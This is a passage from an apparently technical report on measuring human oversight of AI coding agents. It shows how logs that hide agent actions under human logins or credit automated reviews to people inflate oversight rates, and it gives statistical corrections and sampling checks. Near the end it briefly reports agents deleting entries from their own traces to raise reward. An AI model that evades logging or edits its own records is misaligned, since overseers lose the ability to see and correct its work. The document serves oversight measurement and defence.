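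People take part in pull requests in different ways. About 26% of people's comments on the agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on the human ones. Duma and colleagues also had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed, although they note that a maintainer may have read the code without commenting.

The direction of the bias can also depend on whether the developer who started the agent counts as its reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agent pull requests appear to get more or less independent review than human ones. In airbyte, counting a merge as approval would reverse the bias. By that measure, people approved 80 of the 169 agent pull requests (47%), while 153 of the 162 human ones (94%) had either another person's approval or a merge by the author. A hidden agent's pull request would count as overseen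 if its developer merged it, making *h* higher than *r*. But if the agent merged the work using the developer's login, no person approved it.

### Participation and intervention figures

The direction is easier to establish for the share of all work in which a human took part. Write *T* for the total number of actions, human and agent. The recorded figure counts all *H* hidden agent actions as human participation. Only *hH* of them really had a human reviewer, so

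recorded share − true share = (1 − *h*)*H* / *T*.

The logged oversight rate can't be lower than the true rate, and the two are equal only if people reviewed every hidden action. In the running example, people did not review 5,200 hidden actions out of 100,000 total actions, so the true oversight rate is 92.8%, not 98%. This correction raises the share of work that the agent did without a person from 2% to 7.2%, which means the log counted most of the unsupervised work as overseen.

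Interventions per agent action are also too high. Let *I* be the number of times people stopped or redirected the agent. The recorded figure divides *I* by the visible actions alone, while the true figure divides it by all the agent's actions:

true interventions per action = *I* / (20,000 + *H*) = (1 − *m*) × recorded interventions per action.

If people intervened 400 times in the example, the recorded rate would be 2 per 100 agent actions and the true rate about 1.4. This holds only if the log counts every intervention, including those that stopped a hidden action. If interventions in hidden actions are missing too, the numerator and the denominator are both too low, and whether the recorded rate is too high or too low again depends on whether people interrupted hidden or recorded agent actions more often. Counting an orchestrator's automatic prompts as human instructions inflates the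 numerator and raises the recorded rate further.

### Approvals that no person gave

Approver misattribution has a certain direction because it only adds to the numerator. Suppose a share *w* of the agent actions with a logged human approval had no approval from a person. The rate then falls from *r* to

*r*(1 − *w*).

With *w* at 5%, 900 of the 18,000 approvals in the running example were automatic. The oversight rate is then 17,100 out of 20,000, or 85.5%, even if no agent actions are hidden in the log.

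A value of 5% is plausible. Duma and colleagues found automated reviewers using ordinary user accounts and removed 588 of their comments from those labelled human on agent pull requests. They kept 11,118, so if both counts cover the same pull requests, about 5% of the comments originally labelled human were automated. The share of false approvals could be higher or lower, since most comments aren't approvals.

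AI reviews posted from a human's account in a single project can noticeably inflate an oversight rate. On 220 of crewAI's 283 agent pull requests, a maintainer's account posted a comment that opened by saying AI agents had done the review. On 162 of those, it was the only comment from anyone but the author. Across the five projects that Qi and colleagues studied, including crewAI, 89% of agent pull requests had a review or comment from another account. Counting those 162 as unreviewed would lower the figure to about 74%, provided that none of them was also approved by a human without a comment.

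Approver misattribution can also outweigh an error in the other direction. If people appeared to have reviewed all 8,000 hidden actions in the example, the true rate would seem to be 92.9%, above the recorded 90%. But if 5% of all reviews were automatic, the true rate would be 88.2%.

### How reverse errors can change the direction

So far, every entry logged as the agent's really was the agent's. If some were human actions, the recorded rate is an average over two kinds of work. Let *q* be the share of agent-labelled entries that were really human, *g* the review rate for those entries, and *a* the review rate for the visible actions that really were the agent's. The error is then

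*r* − *θ* = *m*(*a* − *h*) − *q*(*a* − *g*).

The first term is the bias from hidden agent actions, with *a* in place of *r*. The second is the effect of human actions mislabelled as the agent's. If people reviewed those actions less often than the agent's visible ones, the second term lowers the recorded rate and can cancel the first.

In a variant of the example, the agent has 1,000 hidden actions, of which people reviewed 350. Another 1,000 human actions are logged as the agent's, and people reviewed 200 of those. The two errors cancel in the count, so the agent took 20,000 actions, as the log shows. People reviewed 17,800 of the agent's visible actions and 350 of its hidden ones, so the true rate is 18,150 / 20,000, or 90.75%. The recorded 90% is slightly too low, even though people reviewed only 35% of the hidden actions. The participation share is also too low, at 98% instead of 98.15%,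 while the number of interventions per agent action is correct. None of the earlier claims about direction holds here, even though only 5% of the agent-labelled entries are wrong.

Error rates of this size occur in practice. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that, of 325 merged pull requests labelled as agents' work, 6.2% had substantive changes made by people and another 21.8% mixed human and agent changes. None of the 6.2% were labelled as Devin's work. This fits Khosravani and Mockus's finding that labels based on an agent's own account are the most reliable.

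Reverse errors are especially damaging when most logged work is human, because a small percentage of a large group can be many entries. In the running example, mislabelling 1% of 72,000 human actions would add 720 entries to the agent's total. The vaccine simulations were similarly sensitive to false positives. When the test wrongly found the disease in 1% of healthy people, the median ratio of the estimated to the true effect was between 1.08 and 1.38, whichever group's cases the test missed more often.

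### What to check before calling the direction known

Epidemiologists have disagreed about such claims. In a debate over diesel exhaust and lung cancer, one research team argued that errors in its exposure records were probably non-differential and would make the risk look smaller in most scenarios. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, objected that people with cancer may recall their past jobs differently from people without it. It added that non-differential errors can inflate the estimated risk when there are several levels of exposure, and that simulations had produced both overestimates and underestimates.

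For an oversight rate, an organisation would need to establish the following before stating a direction:

- Entries labelled as the agent's contain too few human actions to reverse the result. Checking a sample of these entries by hand would show this, and the check matters most where the labels come from commit messages or whole pull requests.
- People really gave the approvals credited to them, and the log isn't missing many human reviews. Silent reviews would make the recorded rate too low, which could offset false approvals.
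- The same definition of oversight applies to hidden and visible actions. In particular, the organisation has to decide whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer.
- People review hidden agent actions less often than visible ones, or more often, according to evidence about the hidden actions themselves. The average for all entries logged as human is a poor substitute. In the running example it is 60%, while the rate for hidden actions is 35%.
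- The comparison holds for the combined total that the organisation publishes, not just within each team.
- The evidence comes from the same period as the rate. Review habits change, and so do the software settings that determine which actions are hidden.

The organisation needs less evidence to tell which way the participation share is biased, because hidden actions can only inflate it, however often people reviewed them. The organisation still has to rule out reverse errors and missing reviews large enough to cancel this inflation. For interventions per agent action, it also has to confirm that the log counts interventions in hidden actions.

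## Correcting the rate when the logging error rates are known

An organisation that knows how often its log mislabels actions can estimate the true oversight rate, as well as tell whether the recorded rate is too high or too low. The method comes from disease testing, where a test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a formula to correct it. The same formula can correct the agent's recorded share of activity directly. Correcting the oversight rate takes more work, because the correction depends on how the log's errors divide between reviewed and unreviewed actions.

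### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

An action log can be treated as a test in which an agent label is a positive result. Let *π* be the true share of all actions that are the agent's, *S* the log's sensitivity and *C* its specificity. Agent actions with the right label make up *S* × *π* of the log, and human actions with the wrong label make up (1 − *C*) × (1 − *π*). The observed share *p* is the sum of the two:

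*p* = *Sπ* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*π* = (*p* + *C* − 1) / (*S* + *C* − 1).

In the running example, the log labels 20,000 of the agent's 28,000 actions correctly, so its sensitivity is 71.4%. With a specificity of 100%, the formula reduces to *p* / *S*, and the agent's share rises from 20% to 0.20 / 0.714 = 28%, which is correct. With a specificity of 99%, it is

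*π* = (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.714 − 0.01) = 27.0%.

The second estimate is lower because about 730 of the 20,000 actions labeled as the agent's would then be human actions. At these error rates, the agent's logged share would exceed its true share if the true share were below about 3.4%, because human actions logged as the agent's would outnumber agent actions logged as human.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to estimate how much of the Python code on GitHub AI had written. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human ones, measured its two error rates on functions of known origin, and used those rates to correct the share of functions it flagged as AI-written. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors added in December 2024.

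### Why the formula does not fix the oversight rate

Substituting the recorded oversight rate of 90% for *p* in the formula gives 0.90 / 0.714 = 126%, which is impossible. The sensitivity describes how well the log identifies agents among all actions, whereas the 90% is a share of the entries already labeled as agent.

Dividing both counts by the sensitivity gives a possible oversight rate, but still the wrong one. The 18,000 reviewed actions become 25,200 and the 2,000 unreviewed ones become 2,800. The total is now correct at 28,000, but the rate is 25,200 / 28,000, which is 90% again, because scaling both counts by the same factor can't change the ratio between them. This correction in effect assumes that people reviewed 7,200 of the 8,000 hidden actions, when they reviewed only 2,800. An organisation that used it could describe its rate as corrected for misattribution although all of the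 bias remained.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with the case-fatality risk, the share of people with an infection who die of it. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) explains that severely ill people are more likely to seek care and so to enter a surveillance database, which makes the risk of death higher among recorded cases than among all cases. Every remedy it reviews needs outside data on how the recorded cases differ from the rest, not just the total number of missed cases.

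### The odds correction

Correcting an oversight rate requires outside data on two separate sensitivities. Let *S*₁ be the share of reviewed agent actions that the log labels as the agent's, and let *S*₀ be the same share for unreviewed agent actions. If the agent took *N*₁ reviewed and *N*₀ unreviewed actions, and no human action is labeled as the agent's, the log attributes *S*₁*N*₁ reviewed and *S*₀*N*₀ unreviewed actions to the agent.

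The correction is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of reviewed actions for each unreviewed one. A rate of 90% has odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The recorded odds are

odds(*r*) = *S*₁*N*₁ / *S*₀*N*₀ = odds(*θ*) × *S*₁ / *S*₀,

and rearranging gives the correction:

odds(*θ*) = odds(*r*) × *S*₀ / *S*₁.

In the running example, *S*₁ is 18,000 / 20,800 = 86.5% and *S*₀ is 2,000 / 7,200 = 27.8%. The true odds are therefore 9 × 27.8 / 86.5 = 2.89, or a rate of 2.89 / 3.89 = 74.3%. This matches the rate from the full count.

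The correction depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities. If both were half as large, the log would label many more agent actions as human, but a recorded rate of 90% would still correct to 74.3%. If they were equal, the recorded rate would need no correction. With a recorded rate of 90%, the true rate is 81.8% if *S*₀ is half of *S*₁, and 47.4% if it is a tenth.

The other two oversight figures require different error rates. Correcting the share of work in which a human took part requires only *S*₀. Dividing 2,000 by 0.278 gives the 7,200 actions that the agent took without review, so the true share is 92.8%. Correcting the number of interventions per agent action requires only the overall sensitivity, provided the log counts every intervention.

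### When the log also mislabels human actions

If some human actions are logged as agent actions, the general correction uses a matrix of error rates. The matrix below uses the example's sensitivities and a specificity of 99%. Each column shows, for actions of one true kind, the share logged in each category.

| Log entry | Agent, reviewed | Agent, unreviewed | Human, reviewed | Human, unreviewed |
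|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, reviewed | 86.5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Agent, unreviewed | 0% | 27.8% | 0% | 1% |
| Human, reviewed | 13.5% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Human, unreviewed | 0% | 72.2% | 0% | 99% |

Write *M* for this matrix, **x** for the list of four true counts and **y** for the four counts in the log. The log's counts are then **y** = *M***x**, apart from chance variation, and the corrected counts are

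**x** = *M*⁻¹**y**.

The true oversight rate is the first corrected count divided by the sum of the first two. The inverse *M*⁻¹ exists only if the log's categories contain enough information to separate the four true kinds.

The zeros in this matrix mean that the log is always right about whether a person reviewed the action. The calculation then splits into two ordinary Rogan–Gladen corrections, one for the 66,000 reviewed actions and one for the 34,000 unreviewed ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend the same approach for comparing groups whose error rates differ. If *C* is the specificity in both groups, the corrected counts are

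reviewed agent actions = [18,000 − (1 − *C*) × 66,000] / (*S*₁ + *C* − 1)

and

unreviewed agent actions = [2,000 − (1 − *C*) × 34,000] / (*S*₀ + *C* − 1).

The next table applies them to the running example's log, with the two sensitivities held fixed.

| Specificity | Reviewed agent actions | Unreviewed agent actions | Corrected oversight rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20,800 | 7,200 | 74.3% |
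| 99% | 20,272 | 6,199 | 76.6% |
| 97% | 19,177 | 3,955 | 82.9% |
| 95% | 18,028 | 1,317 | 93.2% |
| 94% | 17,433 | −184 | 101.1% |

A drop in specificity from 100% to 95% raises the corrected rate by almost 19 points, from well below the recorded 90% to above it. The change is this large because the log has only 2,000 unreviewed agent entries, and more than 1,600 of them would be human actions if the log mislabelled 5% of unreviewed human actions as agent actions. An organisation therefore needs a precise figure for specificity even when nearly all of its labels for human actions are right.

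False approvals would make some of the zeros nonzero, because some unreviewed actions would be logged as reviewed. Each entry must be a share of the true category, which can differ greatly from the share of the recorded one. If 900 of the 18,000 approvals on the agent's visible actions were automatic, 5% of the approvals would be false. But 2,900 visible agent actions would in fact be unreviewed, and 900 of those, or 31%, would be logged as reviewed.

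Late reviews cause the opposite error. Lipsitch and colleagues describe an epidemic in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after cases. Dividing reported deaths by reported cases then understates the fatality risk by a factor of about 2.8, because many deaths among recent cases have not yet been reported. An oversight rate would be too low for the same reason if agents' activity grew quickly and reviews took weeks. Counting only actions old enough to have been reviewed would correct this, as a similar restriction does for epidemics.

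### Uncertainty in the error rates

So far, the error rates have been exact. In practice they are estimates from a set of actions whose true actor somebody has established, for instance by checking a random subsample. Suppose this set contains *n*ₐ agent actions and *n*ₕ human ones, and the log has *n* entries. The approximate variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is then

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *π*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*ₐ + (1 − *π*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*n*ₕ] / (*S* + *C* − 1)².

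With 100 known actions of each kind, a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 99%, the agent's estimated share of 27.0% has a 95% interval of about 23% to 31%. The log's 100,000 entries contribute less than 1% of the variance, so a longer log would hardly narrow the interval. These intervals treat the errors as normally distributed, so they can be unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly for this reason.

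The oversight rate is harder to estimate precisely. If specificity is perfect and the organisation estimates *S*₁ from 100 reviewed agent actions and *S*₀ from 100 unreviewed ones, the 95% interval around 74.3% runs from about 68% to 80%. Most of this uncertainty comes from *S*₀, since only about 28 of the 100 unreviewed actions would be logged as the agent's.

The variance formula divides by the square of *S* + *C* − 1, which is known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect log and 0 for a log that is as likely to put an agent label on a human action as on an agent action. When *J* is 0, the labels carry no information about who acted, and the formula divides by zero. Halving *J* doubles the standard error, other things being equal. In the running example, *J* is 0.87 for reviewed actions but only 0.28 for unreviewed ones, even with perfect specificity, so the correction is less stable for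 unreviewed actions.

Edwards and colleagues give an example in which one person's test result changes the corrected estimate substantially. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid tests for HIV were positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study that compared the rapid test with a better one, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates reduces the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found two.

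*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyzed a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, and found a similar weakness in a much larger sample. The survey had 50 positive results among 3,330 people, or 1.5%, while the test had given two false positives among 401 people known not to have had the disease. The paper concludes that these data do not settle how common past infection was. The estimate depended heavily on the false positive rate but changed little for sensitivities between 80% and 95%. Logs in which agents account for only 1% or 2% of entries would pose the same problem.

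If an estimate is below 0% or above 100%, the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share, except by chance. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving such combinations of error rates out of a sensitivity analysis, and note that the rates may not apply to the data. Some researchers instead replace a negative estimate with zero, which gives a possible value but hides this warning. In the running example, replacing −184 with zero would produce an oversight rate of 100%.

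The correction fails in a way that is harder to notice when the count is zero. If a log showed no unreviewed agent actions, the odds correction would return 100% for any *S*₀ above zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, involving an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check for failed conversations passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. A language model also graded the conversations, but its grades had no effect on the check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and none of these notes led to a recorded failure. An action log could fail in the same way if agents signed their commit messages but the log recorded only the account, and no formula could then recover the number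 of missing actions from the logged count of zero.

### Corrections for language-model judges

Most recent work on this correction concerns "LLM-as-a-judge" evaluation, in which one language model grades another's answers. The judge's verdict corresponds to the log's label, and a human verdict to the true actor.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first tested the correction in a simulation. The simulated judge correctly identified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. It graded 1,000 answers, plus another 200 with known labels that were used to estimate its error rates. The judge's raw score was too high when the graded model's true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. The simulation was run 10,000 times at each of 21 accuracy levels. At all but a few levels, the 95% intervals around the raw score almost never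 contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The researchers then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

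Lee and colleagues also asked whether the judge was worth using, since the same human votes could estimate the win rate directly. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the direct one. Similarly, an organisation that has carefully checked a few hundred actions could find that those checks alone give a better estimate of the oversight rate than the corrected log does.

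The matrix form lost even more precision. In a simulation with six grades instead of two, the judge graded an average of 312 of 1,000 items "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, and the correction moved the estimate from 322 to 280, which is almost as far off. The standard error for that grade rose from 3.4 to 11.8. With more categories, more error rates have to be estimated from the same 200 labelled items.

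Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) got much wider intervals from fewer votes in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They compared three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, and again used 10% of the votes to estimate the error rates. *J* was only between 0.14 and 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide on average, so they were almost useless. Other methods that combine the human votes with the judge's verdicts gave intervals of 27 to 30 points from the same data.

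### Error rates borrowed from elsewhere

An organisation can safely use error rates from another team, another tool or an earlier month, instead of checking its own log, only if its log mislabels each kind of action as often as the log that supplied the rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction then remains valid even if the true share differs. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the test data but ranged from 25% to 75% in the data used to estimate the error rates. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the true share shifted, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14.

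The overall sensitivity of an action log isn't stable in this way, because it averages *S*₁ and *S*₀. In the running example it is 71.4%. If people reviewed only half of the agent's actions, it would fall to 57.2%, even if the log's error rates for reviewed and unreviewed actions stayed the same. *S*₁ and *S*₀ are therefore safer to reuse than their average, but they can change too.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can make an estimate worse when it uses error rates that don't fit the data being corrected. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two language-model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals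 that excluded the true difference. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). With separate error rates for each model, the intervals included the true difference but ran from about −64 to at least +35 points.

The mathematics questions were a milder case. The study could not establish that *J* differed between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the two were practically equal. So failing to find a difference between two teams' error rates is weak evidence that one team can use the other's. Fiedler's results concern comparisons between models, which are more fragile than single estimates, but a single estimated oversight rate can also be wrong.

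The two open-source projects discussed earlier, airbyte and crewAI, show how far error rates borrowed from another log can throw off the correction. Suppose that each project's log misses 28.6% of agent pull requests, as in the running example, and that people approve the hidden ones as often as human ones. In airbyte, *S*₁ would then be 91.0% and *S*₀ 61.6%. In crewAI, where people approve work under a person's name more often, *S*₁ would be 27.5% and *S*₀ 88.9%. Correcting the running example's recorded 90% with airbyte's error rates gives 85.9%, and using crewAI's gives 96.7%. The true rate is 74.3%, so the organisation would have done better to publish the uncorrected 90% than to correct it with crewAI's rates. Comparing the logs' overall miss rates would not have revealed the problem, because they are the same in all three.

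Differences between tools can be just as large. If a log identifies agents only by their accounts, a sensitivity measured while staff used GitHub's Copilot agent would be far too high after they switched to Claude Code, which rarely commits under its own account. A software update can have a similar effect if it changes whether a tool names itself in commits.

Published corrections often apply error rates measured on one dataset to another without testing whether they are the same there. Daniotti and colleagues measured how often their classifier recognised AI-written code by testing it on functions that three OpenAI models had written from descriptions. If the classifier recognises developers' real AI-assisted code less often, for example because they edit it or use other models, then the paper's figure of 30.1% is too low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured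 GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of these compared two human reviewers, which none of the 164 did. The paper calls the transfer "plausible but untested".

An organisation that wants to correct its oversight rate should therefore measure *S*₁, *S*₀ and the specificity on its own log, for the same tools and period as the rate. If it has only another team's figures, it would be safer to treat them as a rough guide to the possible range and report bounds instead of a single corrected number.

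## Checking a random subsample to find the hidden agent actions

An organisation that doesn't know its log's error rates can measure them by picking entries at random and finding out who took each action. A few hundred checks can give a usable estimate of the true oversight rate, as long as the sample includes entries logged as human and the investigators can recognise an agent's work.

### Two-phase sampling

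Statisticians call this design two-phase or double sampling. In the first phase, every item gets a label that is easy to obtain but sometimes wrong. In the second, a random subsample also gets a more reliable label that takes more work to obtain. Comparing the two labels in the subsample shows how often the first is wrong, and the statistician scales that result up to all the items. In an action log, the first label is the actor field that every entry already has, and the second is the result of an investigation.

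Sang, Lopiano and colleagues (2013), in *Adjusting for Misclassification*, trace the method to the statistician Tenenbein, who proposed it in 1970, and explain why the US Department of Agriculture needed it. Each June, the department estimates the number of US farms by surveying randomly chosen areas of about a square mile. Field staff first sorted the land in each area into agricultural and non-agricultural, without interviewing anyone, and then returned only to the agricultural land. The department had assumed that staff labelled the land correctly. But in 2007 the survey's total differed from that of the five-yearly farm census by more than sampling error could explain. In 2009 the department returned to a fifth of the survey areas and checked the land labelled non-agricultural. If the error rates were the same in the other areas, the survey had missed about 580,000 farms.

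About 86% of the missed farms were on land that staff had marked as having "no potential", the least promising category. Only 6% of the parcels checked in that category were farms, compared with 20% of those marked as having potential, but the check covered 14,628 parcels in the first category and 487 in the second. An organisation that investigates only suspicious-looking entries logged as human could likewise miss most of its hidden agent actions.

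The sample has to include entries logged as human because all the hidden actions are there. Checking entries logged as the agent's shows how many were really human actions, but it doesn't help estimate the miss rate, *m*. The census of code repositories has this limitation because Khosravani and Mockus hand-checked only items their detectors had found.

Known incidents don't reveal the miss rate either. Suppose a security team has traced 50 damaging actions to agents using employees' logins. The log contains at least 50 hidden actions but could contain 50,000, because nobody has examined the entries that caused no trouble. Incidents are also a poor basis for estimating *h*, the oversight rate among hidden actions, if review prevents some of the damage, because unreviewed actions would then be overrepresented.

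### The 400-entry check

In the running example, suppose the organisation picks 400 of the 80,000 human-logged entries at random and investigates each one. It finds that agents carried out 40 of them. People had reviewed 14 of those 40 but not the other 26.

Each checked entry represents 200 entries in the log (80,000 / 400), so the estimates are

hidden agent actions = 40 × 200 = 8,000

and

reviewed hidden actions = 14 × 200 = 2,800.

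Adding these to the 20,000 visible agent actions, of which people reviewed 18,000, gives the true oversight rate:

*θ* = (18,000 + 2,800) / (20,000 + 8,000) = 74.3%.

The estimated miss rate is 8,000 / 28,000, or 28.6%. All these estimates equal the true values used earlier, but estimates from a real sample would do so only by chance. A different sample of 400 entries might have contained 33 or 48 hidden actions, so each estimate needs an interval.

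For the share of human-logged entries that are hidden agent actions, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when the share is small. With an observed share *s*, a sample of *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *s* = 0.10 and *n* = 400, the interval is (0.1048 ± 0.0298) / 1.0096, or 7.4% to 13.3%. The log therefore contains about 5,900 to 10,700 hidden agent actions, and the miss rate is 23% to 35%.

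The interval for *θ* is harder to calculate because the sample affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The delta method deals with this by treating the fraction as a straight line close to the estimate. Each checked entry gets a score for how it pulls on *θ*:

| Checked entry | Number | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden agent action, reviewed | 14 | 1 − *θ* = 0.257 |
| Hidden agent action, not reviewed | 26 | −*θ* = −0.743 |
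| Human action | 360 | 0 |

The standard deviation of the 400 scores is 0.191. Dividing by √400 gives the standard error of their average, and multiplying by 80,000 / 28,000 converts that into the standard error of *θ*:

(80,000 / 28,000) × 0.191 / √400 = 0.027.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 74.3%, from about 69% to 80%. The organisation would have to check about 1,600 entries to halve its width.

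The recorded rate of 90% is well outside this interval. The sample is also direct evidence that the recorded rate is too high. People reviewed 14 of the 40 hidden actions it found, or 35%, and the Wilson interval for *h* runs from 22% to 50%, far below 90%. Only the 26 unreviewed actions affect the share of all work in which a human took part. They scale up to 5,200 and lower that share from 98% to 92.8%, with an interval of about 90.5% to 94.4%.

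### Which entries to check

The organisation can get a narrower interval from the same number of checks by sampling separately from two strata, reviewed and unreviewed entries, because the log shows which human-logged entries people reviewed. In the example, hidden agent actions make up 5.8% of the 48,000 reviewed entries and 16.3% of the 32,000 unreviewed ones. Finding an unreviewed hidden action also changes *θ* almost three times as much as finding a reviewed one. The best division of 400 checks is therefore about 100 reviewed and 300 unreviewed entries, which narrows the interval from ±5.4 points to ±4.1. A simple random sample would need about 690 checks to do as well.

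The organisation must then scale up each group's result separately. If it found 6 hidden actions among the 100 reviewed entries and 49 among the 300 unreviewed ones, it would estimate 48,000 × 6/100 = 2,880 reviewed hidden actions and 32,000 × 49/300 = 5,227 unreviewed ones. That gives a *θ* of 74.3% again. Treating the 400 entries as one random sample would give 11,000 hidden actions and a *θ* of 62%, because the sample deliberately contains a larger share of unreviewed entries than the full set does.

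The best way to divide the sample among groups depends on the rates that the organisation is trying to measure, so it may need a small pilot or last year's results to estimate them. The Department of Agriculture chose a compromise for its follow-up survey. Heavily cultivated land made up 53% of the areas eligible for checking but only 16% of the correction from land labelled non-agricultural, and it got 27% of the sample. The least cultivated farmland made up 17% of the areas and half of the correction, and it got 39% of the sample. An organisation might group its log entries by team, coding tool or type of account in the same way, and should check at least some entries in every group.

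Actions also come in clusters. One agent session can produce dozens of actions under the same login, so usually either all of them are hidden or none are. This does no harm if the organisation picks 400 separate entries at random. It may prefer to pick 40 sessions and check ten actions in each, since a single investigation can often settle a whole session, but those 400 checks contain less information. The loss is measured by the design effect,

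1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*,

where *b* is the number of checks per session and *ρ* (rho) runs from 0, if actions in the same session are no more alike than others, to 1, if they are identical. With ten checks per session and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and 400 checks are worth only about 73 independent ones. The interval for *θ* would widen to about 62% to 87%. Sampling by employee has the same drawback, and it is worse if a few heavy users of agents account for most of the hidden actions.

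*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring clusters in a related problem, where logs lost agents' actions altogether. When the simulated logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true number of actions in only 57% of trials in one test environment. Allowing for differences between the agents' work sessions raised this to 95%, but made the intervals 2.5 to 3 times as wide.

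### When the check finds no hidden actions

Finding no hidden agent actions in a random sample doesn't prove that the log has none. If a share *s* of the human-logged entries were hidden agent actions, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be (1 − *s*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 1%, so any share up to about 1% remains plausible. More generally, if *n* checks find none, the upper 95% limit on the share is about 3 / *n*, a result known as the rule of three.

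In the running example, 1% of the human-logged entries is 800 actions. If people reviewed none of them, the true oversight rate would be 18,000 / 20,800, or 86.5%, so the estimate could be off by up to 3.5 points even if the sample contains no agent actions. Reducing the limit to 80 actions would require checking 3,000 entries without finding an agent action.

The rule assumes the checks are independent. If the 300 entries came from 30 sessions, each consisting entirely of hidden agent actions or entirely of human actions, the organisation would effectively have made 30 checks, and the limit would be about 10%, or 8,000 actions.

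Entries logged as the agent's also need to be sampled separately, because the calculations above assume that all 20,000 are correct. A sample with no errors would still leave some doubt. The census's account-based labels were correct in 92 out of 92 cases in each snapshot, but the Wilson interval still allows an error rate as high as 4%. In the running example, that would be 800 human actions logged as the agent's.

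### Establishing who really acted

Investigators need evidence that doesn't come from the actor field. The most direct kind is telemetry, the agent software's own record of what the agent did. Anthropic offers its business customers a version of this for Claude Code. When someone merges a pull request, the system extracts the added lines, finds Claude Code sessions that edited the same files within a certain period, and compares the lines with what Claude Code wrote in those sessions.

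A match is good evidence that the agent took part, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that it didn't. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* explains that the calculation counts only code where the company has high confidence in Claude Code's involvement. The feature also requires GitHub's cloud service, isn't offered to users of Anthropic's developer console, and can't detect other companies' agents. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when doing so raised their reward, in some cases without being asked. Records that the agent can't edit are therefore better evidence than records it can edit.

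Billing records have this advantage because the AI provider keeps them. They can show that an employee's account was sending requests to a model at 10:42, the same time the log records a commit under that employee's name. But employees can work while their agents do something else. If an agent is active for half the working day, about half of an employee's own commits will coincide with its activity by chance. Billing records also miss agents that employees pay for themselves, and a flat monthly subscription may not produce a record of each request.

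Records from the employee's computer can be more specific, because they may show which program started Git, and so whether an agent or a person ran the command. They don't cover agents that run on a provider's servers, and the company may have deleted the records by the time anyone looks.

Investigators can also ask the developer. This is the only method that might uncover an agent on a personal laptop, but developers forget, and some won't admit to breaking a rule about AI use. Khosravani and Mockus similarly note that developers' answers to surveys may reflect what respondents think is socially acceptable. Answers are probably more reliable if the investigator asks about one specific action within days of it and promises that nobody will be punished.

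Better records at the time of each action would make hidden agent actions easier to find. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording AI contributions to code alongside human ones in a format that any company's tools can use.

### If the investigation also misses agents

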